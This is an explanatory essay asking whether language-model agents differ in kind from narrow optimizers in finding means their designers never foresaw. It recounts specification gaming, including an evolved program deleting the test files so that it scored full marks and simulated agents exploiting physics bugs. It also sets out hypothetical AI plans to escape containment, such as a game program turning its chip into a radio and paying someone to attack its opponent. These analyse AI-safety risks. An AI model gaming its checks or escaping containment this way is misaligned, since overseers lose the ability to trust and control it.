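# Broad knowledge and unforeseen means: do language-model agents differ in kind from narrow optimizers?

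## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A chess engine looks for winning moves and a pricing program looks for profitable prices, and neither holds any information about the world outside its task. An agent that runs on a large language model has much broader information to draw on. A large language model is the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and in doing so picks up a great deal about people, software and institutions. Many writers on AI safety argue that this breadth lets such an agent find ways to its goal that nobody prepared for, and that it therefore differs in kind from a program that only searches the options its designers gave it.

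The dispute affects how deployers can guard against hazards. Someone who deploys a chess engine can describe in a sentence everything it will ever output. Describing outputs in advance should also work for a broad agent, with longer lists and better tests, if the agent differs from the engine only in degree. But if it differs in kind, forbidding hazards one at a time may fail however long the list grows.

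### How each system chooses its next action

A narrow optimizer is a program that searches for high scores on one task using only the moves and feedback of that task. Its action interface, meaning the set of actions it can take, is usually easy to write down. It might be the legal moves on a board or the whole-dollar prices from one to a hundred. Typically the program lists the available actions, estimates the score each would lead to, and takes the one with the highest estimate. A chess engine makes its estimates by playing lines forward on an internal copy of the board and grading the final positions. A pricing program that learns by trial charges a price, records the profit, and adjusts its estimate for that price. An evolutionary algorithm instead scores a whole population of designs, discards the poor ones, and makes slightly altered copies of the rest. None of these methods requires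 knowledge of what the pieces, prices or designs represent.

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling a tool, receiving the result and acting again. The word "agent" was used loosely for years. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls crowdsourcing 211 definitions before settling on a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents in nearly the same terms. They pursue goals that users often state in ordinary language, using tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface.

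Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. A program surrounding the model, called the harness, first combines standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the machine and the user's request into one text. It converts this text into tokens, which are numbered pieces of a vocabulary, and passes them to the model. The model then produces new tokens one at a time, sampling each from the probabilities it computes for the next token. The result is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. When the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the text, and passes the full text back to the model. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

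Codex has a shell tool, which takes a command as text and runs it on the user's computer. An interface that lists only this one tool can therefore give the agent access to every program on the machine and every program it is able to write. These are too many to try even a small part of them, but the search is manageable because the model has a prior, the probabilities it gives to its options before trying them. A pricing program that starts from nothing treats all hundred prices alike, whereas a language model starts from pretrained world knowledge, which is what it learned about the world from its training text before being given a task. It therefore gives most of its probability to commands that make some sense in the situation.

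### The argument in four steps

Laid out as premises and conclusions, the argument runs as follows.

1. A narrow system searches a bounded space, the moves of one task.
2. A system with broad knowledge can relate many fields to one another, and so can build plans that pass through several of them.
3. Such a system will therefore find means for which neither its designers nor its environment had prepared.
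4. It therefore differs in kind from a narrow system.

The clearest early source is a group of pages that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote from 2015 onwards for Arbital, a reference website. Language-model agents did not exist then, so Yudkowsky was writing about hypothetical "advanced agents". People have since applied the argument to systems in everyday use.

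The stock illustration predates Arbital. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, observes that bees build hives and beavers build dams, and that neither can learn the other's trade, while a human who watches them can learn both. In the Arbital page *General intelligence*, the human also imagines a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. This detail supports the argument more than the breadth shown by learning two trades, because the honeycomb dam belongs to neither trade and only someone who can think about both together will come up with it.

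Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls this capacity cross-domain consequentialism. Consequentialism here means choosing actions for their expected consequences. A cross-domain consequentialist works backwards from a desired outcome Z to a cause of Z, then to a cause of that cause, and so on to an action it can take now, even though each link belongs to a different field. *General intelligence* gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo could not phone Lee in the middle of the night to spoil his sleep, although that would also have raised its chances of winning. A general system with the same goal might work out that it faces a human, that humans need sleep, that a ringing phone wakes them and that some internet services place calls. It would need all of these facts together to find the plan.

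### Rich domains and cognitive uncontainability

Yudkowsky's reason for expecting such plans to exist rests on a thought experiment about chess. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky defines "logical" chess as a game in which the universe contains only the board and two players, and the rules of chess are the laws of physics. Real-world chess takes place in a room, where a player can also bribe, drug or shoot the opponent, or move the pieces while nobody is looking. Yudkowsky has also listed other options, from the mild to the absurd: choose a move likely to fool this particular opponent, be annoying, offer candy, pay off the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. A player could even force a badly designed circuit to behave as a radio, get onto a nearby wireless network, and build a smarter agent on the internet to take over the job.

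The room is a rich domain, which means it is too large and irregular for people to search it fully or set firm limits on what can happen in it. Logical tic-tac-toe is the standard contrast, since a person can work through every possible game and prove that good play ends in a draw. Almost every real situation is rich by this definition, because things in the world keep affecting one another. Even tic-tac-toe becomes a rich domain when a real computer plays it. Yudkowsky imagines a program that turns its own transistors into a radio, reaches the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face.

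Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. An agent that operates in a rich domain may be uncontainable in this sense. Whether it is depends on the domain and the observer. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, because the novice cannot imagine everything it might play, but it is containable in the room, because the novice knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. An agent is strongly uncontainable when people would not recognize its winning strategy even if they saw it beforehand. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house would understand a scheme for running river water over its surfaces, but would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because they would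 lack the facts that explain why it works.

Yudkowsky concedes that an agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than people. It may be less competent overall but search a part of the space that people handle badly, and Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. If so, a surprise is weak evidence for the argument, because designers can fail to anticipate even a very simple program, and the surprise alone doesn't show whether broad knowledge played a part.

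Bostrom and Yudkowsky extend the point with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers were not champions themselves, so if they had typed in the move they thought best for every position, the machine could have played no better than they did. To get a stronger player, they had to give up predicting its individual moves and could be confident only that the moves would tend towards a win. A good narrow optimizer therefore normally makes unforeseen moves. The step from broad knowledge to unforeseen means is reasonable, but it does not separate the broad system from the narrow one unless the broad system finds kinds of means that the narrow one does not.

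### Permitted, reachable and foreseen means

"It found something nobody expected" combines three questions that need separate answers, and it helps to have a term for each. The terms are only labels for comparing the cases, and none of the writers above uses them this way.

Permitted means are all the sequences of actions that the interface and the environment actually allow, whether or not anyone has thought of them. "Permitted" does not imply approval. If nobody guards the referees, bribing them is a permitted means in real-world chess, regardless of the rulebook. In Codex, for example, the prompt includes a message that describes the sandbox, the restricted area in which the agent's shell commands run, and lists the folders the agent may write to. Bolin points out that this sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their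 own limits. What such a tool permits therefore depends on how its supplier built it, not on the wording of the message.

Reachable means are the permitted means that a given system is likely to find with the time and computing power it has. Foreseen means are the permitted means that the designers considered in advance.

An interface can permit a plan that a program has almost no chance of finding. Suppose a system can issue any of 100 commands at each step and its goal takes ten steps. The interface then permits 100^10, or 10^20, plans. Suppose also that exactly one plan works, and that nothing short of the complete plan gives any sign of progress. A program that tries ten million different plans at random then has a one in 10^13 chance of finding the one that works.

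Suppose the system now knows enough about computers to dismiss 97 of the 100 commands at each step as pointless. Three sensible choices remain at each step, which makes 3^10, or 59,049, possible plans. Ten million trials would be enough to try each plan about 169 times. The machine, the permitted commands and the working plan are the same as before, but the system can now find that plan because it knows which commands to ignore.

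The example overstates the value of knowledge in two ways. First, it assumes that the system never rules out a command it needs. If the system keeps the right command with a probability of 90 percent at each step, independently of the other steps, it keeps all ten only about 35 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the correct plan is not among the 59,049 it searches. A strong prior can therefore put a plan out of reach. Second, the example assumes that the environment gives no feedback until the last step. If the environment signaled each correct step, a program with no knowledge would need at most 100 tries per step, or 1,000 in total, which is far fewer than 59,049. Where feedback is frequent and accurate, it can substitute for knowledge, and a narrow optimizer may need nothing else.

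The idea of a rich domain is also loose, because how rich a domain is depends partly on what the searcher already knows. *Advanced agent properties* gives a second account of richness, in which a problem is rich if more computing power keeps yielding better solutions. That account excludes problems that look like a single inaccessible peak in a perfectly flat valley. The all-or-nothing puzzle above looks like that to a program that guesses at random, but a system that knows which commands make sense needs only a modest search to solve it.

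The number of plans the designers failed to foresee is a separate count, and it is the same for both systems. Even if the designers had reviewed a million plans in advance, almost all of the 10^20 would still be unforeseen. Designers routinely work with systems that could use unforeseen means. They have been protected mainly because those systems were unlikely to find the harmful ones, and a good prior weakens that protection.

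### Degree, threshold and kind

Better reach could still be a difference of degree. The philosopher Mortimer Adler developed terms for this sort of question while arguing about whether humans differ from other animals in degree or in kind. In *Intellect* (reprinted in 2020), Adler writes that two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as one runway may be longer than another. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks. Adler calls a difference in kind superficial if an underlying difference of degree explains it, and radical if none could. Ice, water and steam seem to differ in kind, since people can walk on one, swim in another and inhale the third, but the difference is superficial because all three are made of the same molecules, moving to different degrees. *Identity and "The Difference"* (Economos, 1968), a commentary on Adler's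 earlier book on the subject, describes the superficial case as two degrees that lie on either side of a "critical threshold".

Language-model agents and narrow optimizers differ in degree if both have the same capacity, one has more of it, and the effects grow in proportion. A threshold is a point on a continuous scale at which a small increase in the cause produces a large change in the effect. The two systems differ in kind if one has a capacity that the other would lack no matter how much search or data it were given within its design.

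In the plan-counting example, a system that becomes somewhat better at ruling out commands can cross a threshold, from almost certainly missing a particular plan to certainly finding it. With ten sensible commands per step, there are ten billion plans, and ten million trials cover a thousandth of them. With five, there are 9,765,625 plans, and ten million trials cover them all.

Economos objects that a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, so a difference in kind may be trivial. Adler himself also sets aside differences in kind that are merely apparent, where the gap is wide and there happen to be no intermediate cases. Comparing a 1990s chess computer with a modern software agent raises this problem, because two systems so far apart will look different in kind whether or not a continuous path connects them.

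People who give weight to general intelligence also disagree about the last step. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call it a "qualitatively different problem" to design a system that acts safely across thousands of contexts, some of which no human has met. That claim is about the engineer's task, and it would hold even if the systems themselves lay on one continuous scale. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, concedes that generality "admits of degrees" and that no mature formal theory of it exists. But it also says it is a fallacy to argue that, because abilities form a continuum, generality cannot jump sharply. This intermediate position is, in the terms above, a case for a threshold.

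*A case for the least forgiving take on alignment*, an essay Thane Ruthenis published in 2023, claims a difference in kind without hedging. Ruthenis holds that general intelligence is binary, so that a system either has it or does not. He compares it to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A set of rules for manipulating data either has this property or is qualitatively weaker. Ruthenis describes general intelligence as a planning method that can use any model a Turing-complete system constructs, and he holds that it is therefore all-or-nothing too. Some commenters on the essay agreed that there is such a threshold, while others thought general intelligence was a matter of degree. One of the doubters made the good objection that general-purpose computers became Turing-complete decades ago, and that people have since combined them with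 planning algorithms in many ways without the leap one would expect from the theory. Ruthenis can answer that the right planning method was missing, but then the analogy no longer establishes the disputed claim that the planning method itself is all-or-nothing.

Other critics doubt that there is a single scale on which a threshold could be set. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether even humans are truly general, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts systems that combine superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within one domain. On that view, "broad knowledge" is too coarse an explanation, and one would have to name the knowledge that let an agent reach a particular plan.

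The examples also mix differences in knowledge with differences in interface. AlphaGo had no model of telephones or sleep, but it also had no way to make a call. A language model that could output only legal Go moves could not place the call either, however much it knew about tired people. Part of the apparent difference between minds may therefore be a difference between action interfaces, and the comparison is fair only when both systems can take the same actions. When they can, the definition of a difference in kind becomes hard to satisfy, because a program that types random commands into a shell will, given unlimited trials, eventually type every ten-step plan. Anyone who claims a difference in kind has to identify a capacity that trials cannot supply. The most likely place to find one is a situation that occurs only once, such as the night before a match, where there is no feedback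 to learn from and the plan has to be right the first time it is tried.

The same three questions apply to every case, whether the system is an evolved circuit or a team of software agents. What was the system able to do, given its interface and surroundings? What was it likely to find, given its knowledge, feedback and computing power? What had its designers foreseen? If a broad system outdoes a narrow one only because it could take more actions, the interface explains the difference. If both could take the same actions and the broad one found more, the next step is to establish whether the narrow one would have found as much with more search or more data.

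## Evolved circuits and simulated creatures that surprised their designers

The argument's first premise is that a narrow system searches a bounded space. For the argument to work, this must mean that the system stays within the options its designers had in mind. The weaker reading, that the system can do only what its interface and surroundings allow, is true of everything. Evolutionary algorithms are a good test of the stronger reading because they start with almost no information and get only a score for each design they try.

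An evolutionary algorithm represents each design as a string of symbols. It repeatedly scores a population of designs and replaces it with randomly altered copies of the better ones, often splicing together the strings of two parents.

### A tone detector without a clock

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran the first search of this kind directly on a reconfigurable chip, a field-programmable gate array. This is a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on bits in the chip's memory. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that could use only a 10-by-10 corner of the grid and had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at five volts for one and at zero for the other. The task would be easy with a clock to time the input against, but Thompson supplied none. Each cell reacts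 within a few nanoseconds, around 100,000 times faster than the waves it had to time, and many people thought the task impossible.

A string of 1,800 bits described the whole corner, allowing about 10^542 configurations. The algorithm began with fifty random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second tones at each frequency in random order, and scored the circuit by the difference in its average output voltage between the two frequencies. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. For the other 49, the algorithm picked parents by rank, so that the top string would have, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle one. It spliced two parents with a probability of 0.7 and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

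The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant five volts regardless of its input. By generation 220 the best one was roughly copying its input to its output, and by generation 650 it had begun to respond differently to the two tones. Around generation 1,400 the search replaced a tidy partial solution with one whose waveforms, Thompson says, would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The output looked right by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared at about 4,100. Thompson continued the run to generation 5,000, for a total of some 250,000 tests at five seconds each, or about two weeks.

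Thompson then looked for the cells that the circuit needed. About half the cells in the corner had a connected path to the output. A program then fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that didn't worsen the circuit's performance. Thirty-two cells remained unfixed, and a few of these had no connected path to the output. One of them sent its result to no other cell, yet fixing its value badly worsened performance. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

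No engineer had listed that as a way to detect a tone, and Thompson explains why one would be unlikely to. Designing such a circuit on paper would require equations for every interaction between the pieces of metal and silicon. Engineers avoid this by dividing a system into parts and restricting how the parts affect one another, so their training steers them away from most of the 10^542 configurations. The algorithm had no such training, which in this case helped it find a circuit that an informed designer would have ruled out.

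Thompson's one guarantee was that no configuration could damage the chip, because its internal connections all run in one direction. The algorithm could therefore try anything safely, without anyone having to predict which circuits it would produce.

*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* replicates the result on a current type of chip with another evolved tone discriminator.

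### An oscillator that picked up radio signals

Paul Layzell took the idea further with an evolvable motherboard, a board of electronic switches that can connect components in any combination. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which the algorithm had to wire ten transistors into an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. The target rate was 25,000 times a second. Oscillators normally take their timing from a capacitor, but Layzell left capacitors out because Thompson's circuit had shown that an evolved circuit could get its timing from stray electrical properties instead.

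The score rewarded a steady output near the target frequency. It also rewarded any strong output, even noise. Layzell added the second reward because randomly wired transistors almost never oscillate, and without it the search did not get started.

Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators within one percent of the target. Some circuits, however, scored well without oscillating stably. They used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Those signals stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to produce a good score. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground, and they failed when Layzell unplugged it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench lost power.

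The solutions available to the algorithm therefore depended on the whole room. Layzell had specified ten transistors and a set of switches, but the algorithm could also use the computers, the oscilloscope and the soldering iron.

### Loopholes in simulators and tests

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmer must decide in advance what exists in the simulated world and how it affects the device. They are right that a simulated circuit cannot receive radio waves that nobody programmed. But a programmer can write a simulator's rules without foreseeing everything those rules allow.

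*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolutionary algorithms surprised them. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that brings an aircraft to a stop when it lands on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once. The controllers were applying a force too large for the simulator to store, so the value rolled over to zero, and the scoring function scored the result as a very gentle landing.

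In another case, students in a class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe contest on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could name squares extremely far away. Opposing programs enlarged their internal boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. A narrow optimizer had found a way to win that most people would consider outside the game. It did so through its ordinary moves, with no information about computer memory, because naming distant squares won games.

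The third case is GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code. In one experiment, researchers stored the correct answers in text files and scored each candidate program by how closely its output matched them. One candidate deleted the files, which left the test nothing to compare against, so that candidate and the others in its population received full marks. GenProg's interface was far wider than a game board because its candidates were programs that could do what other programs on the machine could do.

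These are anecdotes, which the organizers chose from 90 submissions because they were striking, so the 32 selected don't show how often a search finds a loophole. They are still enough to refute the strong reading of the premise, because that takes only one clear counterexample. Lehman and colleagues also warn that many of the results look obvious in hindsight, so readers may underestimate how surprising they were at the time.

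### Hide-and-seek

The best-documented sequence of surprises comes from reinforcement learning, which is not an evolutionary method. A program starts with more or less random actions, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI used it to train simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in teams. The hiders scored a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them. The seekers scored the reverse. Agents could move the boxes and ramps in the play area and lock them in place, but doing so earned no points. Each game began with a short preparation period in which only the hiders could move.

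At first the seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run away. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to use ramps to climb over the walls. Ten million games after that, the hiders had learned to put the ramps out of reach before the seekers could move.

The researchers expected the sequence to end there. But after about 380 million total episodes, the seekers began to "surf". They used a locked ramp to get on top of a box, then rode the box across the floor to the fort. This worked because the simulator let an agent holding a box move with it even when the agent's feet were off the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box in advance. OpenAI wrote that the six strategies included some "we did not know our environment supported".

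The designers anticipated some misbehavior and penalized agents that strayed too far from the play area, but they did not foresee surfing, even though they had written the rule that made it possible. Baker and colleagues call the space of strategies in their game "inherently bounded", but a bounded space can still contain moves that its designers never noticed.

### What trial and error can reach

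In all these cases, the device or simulator allowed methods its designers had not anticipated, and a search with no understanding of the task found some of them. But each search depended on frequent scores that rewarded partial success. Thompson's earlier experiments, which scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1, failed. Layzell's search needed a reward for mere noise to get started. When OpenAI rewarded simulated agents for reaching unfamiliar states instead of for winning at hide-and-seek, the agents pushed objects around without apparent direction.

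Thompson's algorithm makes an expected 2.7 changes to each 1,800-bit string, so any particular bit flips in about one offspring out of 667. With 49 new strings per generation, a given flip occurs roughly every 14 generations. Suppose an improvement needs ten particular flips. If each flip raises the score and the improved string takes over at once, the search needs roughly 140 generations. If the score rises only when all ten flips occur together, the search needs about 1.7 × 10^28 offspring, which would take more than 10^21 years at five seconds a test.

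This calculation overstates the obstacle, since changes that do not help can survive for a while and combine with later ones. Richard Lenski and colleagues saw this in Avida, a system of self-copying programs that compete for computing time. A logical function that tests whether two numbers are equal evolved in about half of their populations. Lehman and colleagues recount that some of the successful lines had first acquired harmful mutations, two of which cut fitness by half. Blind search can therefore cross a dip in the score, but it is much less likely to cross a long stretch where no change affects the score.

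Evolved solutions also tend to depend on the conditions in which they evolved. When Thompson loaded the evolved population into a different corner of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 percent, and the algorithm needed 100 more generations to restore perfect performance. The circuit worked across the ten-degree range of temperatures present during the run, but faltered when Thompson put a 60-watt bulb beside the chip or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, copied an evolved oscillator to three other chips of the same model. It did not work on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third.

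The hide-and-seek agents adapted to new conditions somewhat better. They coped with slightly more hiders, boxes and ramps than they had trained with. But on five new tests of skills such as counting and building, they did only slightly better than the comparison agents on three of them. OpenAI concluded that agents able to build a shelter in the game could not use that skill elsewhere without a lot of further training.

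None of the searches needed a fact from outside its task. A person trying to cheat on Layzell's test with a radio would have to know that computers emit radio waves and that a strip of metal can act as an aerial. The algorithm needed neither fact, because the signals were already in the room and any circuit that picked them up immediately scored higher. Yudkowsky's imagined tic-tac-toe program also turns its transistors into a radio, but only as the first step in a longer plan. Layzell's algorithm had almost no chance of finding the rest of such a plan, because none of the remaining steps except the last would have raised the score.

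The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. A narrow optimizer's search is limited by what it can reach, which has little to do with what its designers foresaw. This limit isn't absolute, because with unlimited time Thompson's algorithm would have tried all 10^542 configurations. In practice, it reached the ones that a series of rising scores led to. Search guided by a learned prior, as in modern Go programs, can do without some of those intermediate scores.

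## Go and chess programs that find new moves by deep search

Thompson's and Layzell's searches needed a score that rose as they progressed. A Go program gets only one real score per game, a win or a loss, after a hundred or more moves. Yet Go programs find strong moves that experts would have dismissed. They play out possible continuations before choosing a move, and they use learned estimates in place of the missing intermediate scores.

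Go and chess programs can choose only from a fixed set of moves. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to enclose more of the board. On each turn a player can choose one of at most 361 points, pass or resign. The variety comes from the sequences these moves can form. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures for Go of about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game, which allow roughly 10^360 sequences. Its figures for chess, 35 and 80, allow about 10^123. A programmer can therefore list every possible move in advance without knowing how good any of them will turn out to be forty turns later.

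### How AlphaGo searches

AlphaGo combines a search procedure with several neural networks. Its policy network learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players. It assigns a probability to every legal move in a position, and in tests on new positions its top choice matched the human's move 57 percent of the time. The search uses these probabilities as its prior. DeepMind then improved a copy of the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and used the improved copy's games to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

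During its turn, AlphaGo builds a tree of moves, replies, replies to those replies, and so on. Each branch records a move's prior, the number of times the search has visited it, and the average result of those visits. The program repeats four steps many thousands of times:

1. **Selection.** It starts at the current position and follows the highest-scoring branch at each turn until it reaches the edge of the tree.
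2. **Expansion.** It can add the position it has reached to the tree, with a prior from the policy network for each legal move.
3. **Evaluation.** The value network estimates the result from that position. A faster, cruder policy also plays the game out to the end, and AlphaGo averages the two results.
4. **Backup.** It adds the result to the average of every branch along the path and raises each visit count by one.

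AlphaGo then plays the move with the most visits, because a visit count is less sensitive to outliers than an average. The score that guides selection is

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of move *a* so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P(a) is the move's prior from the policy network, N(a) is its number of visits, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant c sets the weight of exploration. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as a move gets more visits.

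Suppose only two moves matter and c is 1. Move A has a prior of 0.5, and every visit to it returns 0.10. Move B has a prior of 0.01 and no visits yet, so its average starts at zero. After 100 simulations, all of A, A scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/101, or about 0.15, and B scores 0.01 × 10, or 0.10, so the search stays with A. But A's bonus shrinks with each visit to A while B's grows. After 187 simulations B leads by 0.1367 to 0.1364, so the next simulation tries B. If visits to B return 0.30, its score jumps to about 0.37 and the search keeps going back to it. After 375 simulations B has more visits than A, and AlphaGo would play it.

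If B's prior were one in 10,000, the search would first visit B only after about a million simulations, and B would need about a million more to overtake A. For small priors, the wait grows with the inverse square of the prior, so a prior ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as much search. The wait is always finite, because the policy network gives every legal move a probability above zero. Silver and colleagues note that this kind of search converges on perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit.

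They also found that the policy network trained on human games made a better prior than the stronger one trained by self-play. They suspect this is because people consider a diverse set of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrates on the single best one.

### Move 37

In March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the right edge, diagonally above a white stone. Go teachers discourage such moves because they let the opponent take secure territory along the side in return for influence over the center, which is harder to turn into points. Google said in a statement after the match, reproduced by History of Information, that the chance of a human playing the move was one in 10,000.

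Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, found the move odd at first, then beautiful. He later told Google Arts & Culture that it went against all conventional teaching and that no experienced player would have made it. Bailey's *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* reports that Lee took 15 minutes to reply. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine until he saw this move, and that AlphaGo was surely creative.

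AlphaGo's prior, which came from human games, gave the move a very low probability. AlphaGo still found the move because its evaluations favored it and its search was large enough to overcome the low prior. Those evaluations came from self-play and from continuations that AlphaGo played to the end. The version that beat Fan Hui used 1,202 processors, and a single processor thread could play out about 1,000 games a second from an empty board, so AlphaGo could run millions of simulations. The two-move example gives only a rough idea of how many it needed, because AlphaGo adjusted its raw priors before using them.

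None of the designers had foreseen the move. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes a member of the team as saying that they create only the data and the training algorithms, and that the moves are out of their hands. But humans also play such rare moves. In the fourth game Lee played move 78, which also had a one in 10,000 chance of being played according to Google's data, and he won. It was AlphaGo's only loss in the match.

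### Learning without human games

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which starts from the rules alone. Unlike AlphaGo, it has no human prior on which its inventions could depend. Its network begins with random settings and plays against itself, using a tree search much like AlphaGo's. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network's priors towards the moves that the search visited most, and its value estimates towards the actual results. The next search starts from better priors and reaches further.

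*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program built this way, beat a version of AlphaGo by 89 games to 11. That version had won every game against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Human knowledge was therefore unnecessary for Go, but the programs without it had exact rules and a clear result for every game, and they played a very large number of games.

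AlphaZero's chess is partly familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many close matches between human chess concepts and patterns that formed inside the network during training, even though it trained without human games.

### Teaching the moves to people

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract chess concepts that AlphaZero uses and human players lack, and to teach them to people. They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines from the same search tree, and looked for a simple direction along which the activity was higher for the preferred line.

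The researchers first tested whether each candidate concept was useful by trying to teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. This eliminated 97.6 percent of them. They then removed 27.1 percent of the rest as familiar, because patterns from human games could account for those concepts at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words. Together they matched AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

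In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakened Black's king just enough for a later sacrifice of the white queen to work. Provoking a weakness is a standard idea, but giving up a queen for long-term advantage is rare because players learn to protect their most valuable piece. Schut and colleagues conjecture that people have built up expectations about which ideas suit which positions, and that AlphaZero's expectations are different. On this account, the grandmasters' expectations kept them from examining the move.

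Four players are too few to establish a general result, and the study had no comparison group that practiced without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The researchers acknowledge that the lesson may only have primed the players to look for stranger moves. That would reveal less about concepts, though the players' prior would still have changed.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied Go on a much larger scale. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, they examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, an open-source program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero, to compare the win rate after each human move with the win rate after KataGo's own choice. They counted a move as novel if it made the sequence of moves up to that point different from every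 earlier game in the data.

The quality of play had changed little in 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before the programs, novel moves were worse than other moves by 0.61 percentage points of win rate. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which closed most of the gap.

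Memorization explains only part of the improvement. Quality also rose among the 60 percent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and it rose after move 20, by which point nearly every game has departed from all recorded sequences. Shin and colleagues do not claim that novelty caused the improvement, but there is better evidence that the programs did. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study in which Go players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while players serving in the Korean army, who had no access, did not.

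The change in style was smaller at the start of the game. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games between humans since 1600 and found only a modest, short-lived disruption in opening moves. The analysis centers on the first two moves, where players have few sensible choices, so it is consistent with a larger change later in the opening.

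Few of these moves are as hard for people to understand as Yudkowsky's air conditioner would have been in the 11th century. Professionals can study them, see at least some of their point, and use similar ideas in positions the programs never showed them. People had not foreseen the moves because they had not searched those lines of play.

### Where deep search fails

A superhuman program can still miss something an amateur would see. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could only place stones or pass, like any player, but it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training rewarded it for beating KataGo, whether or not it played well.

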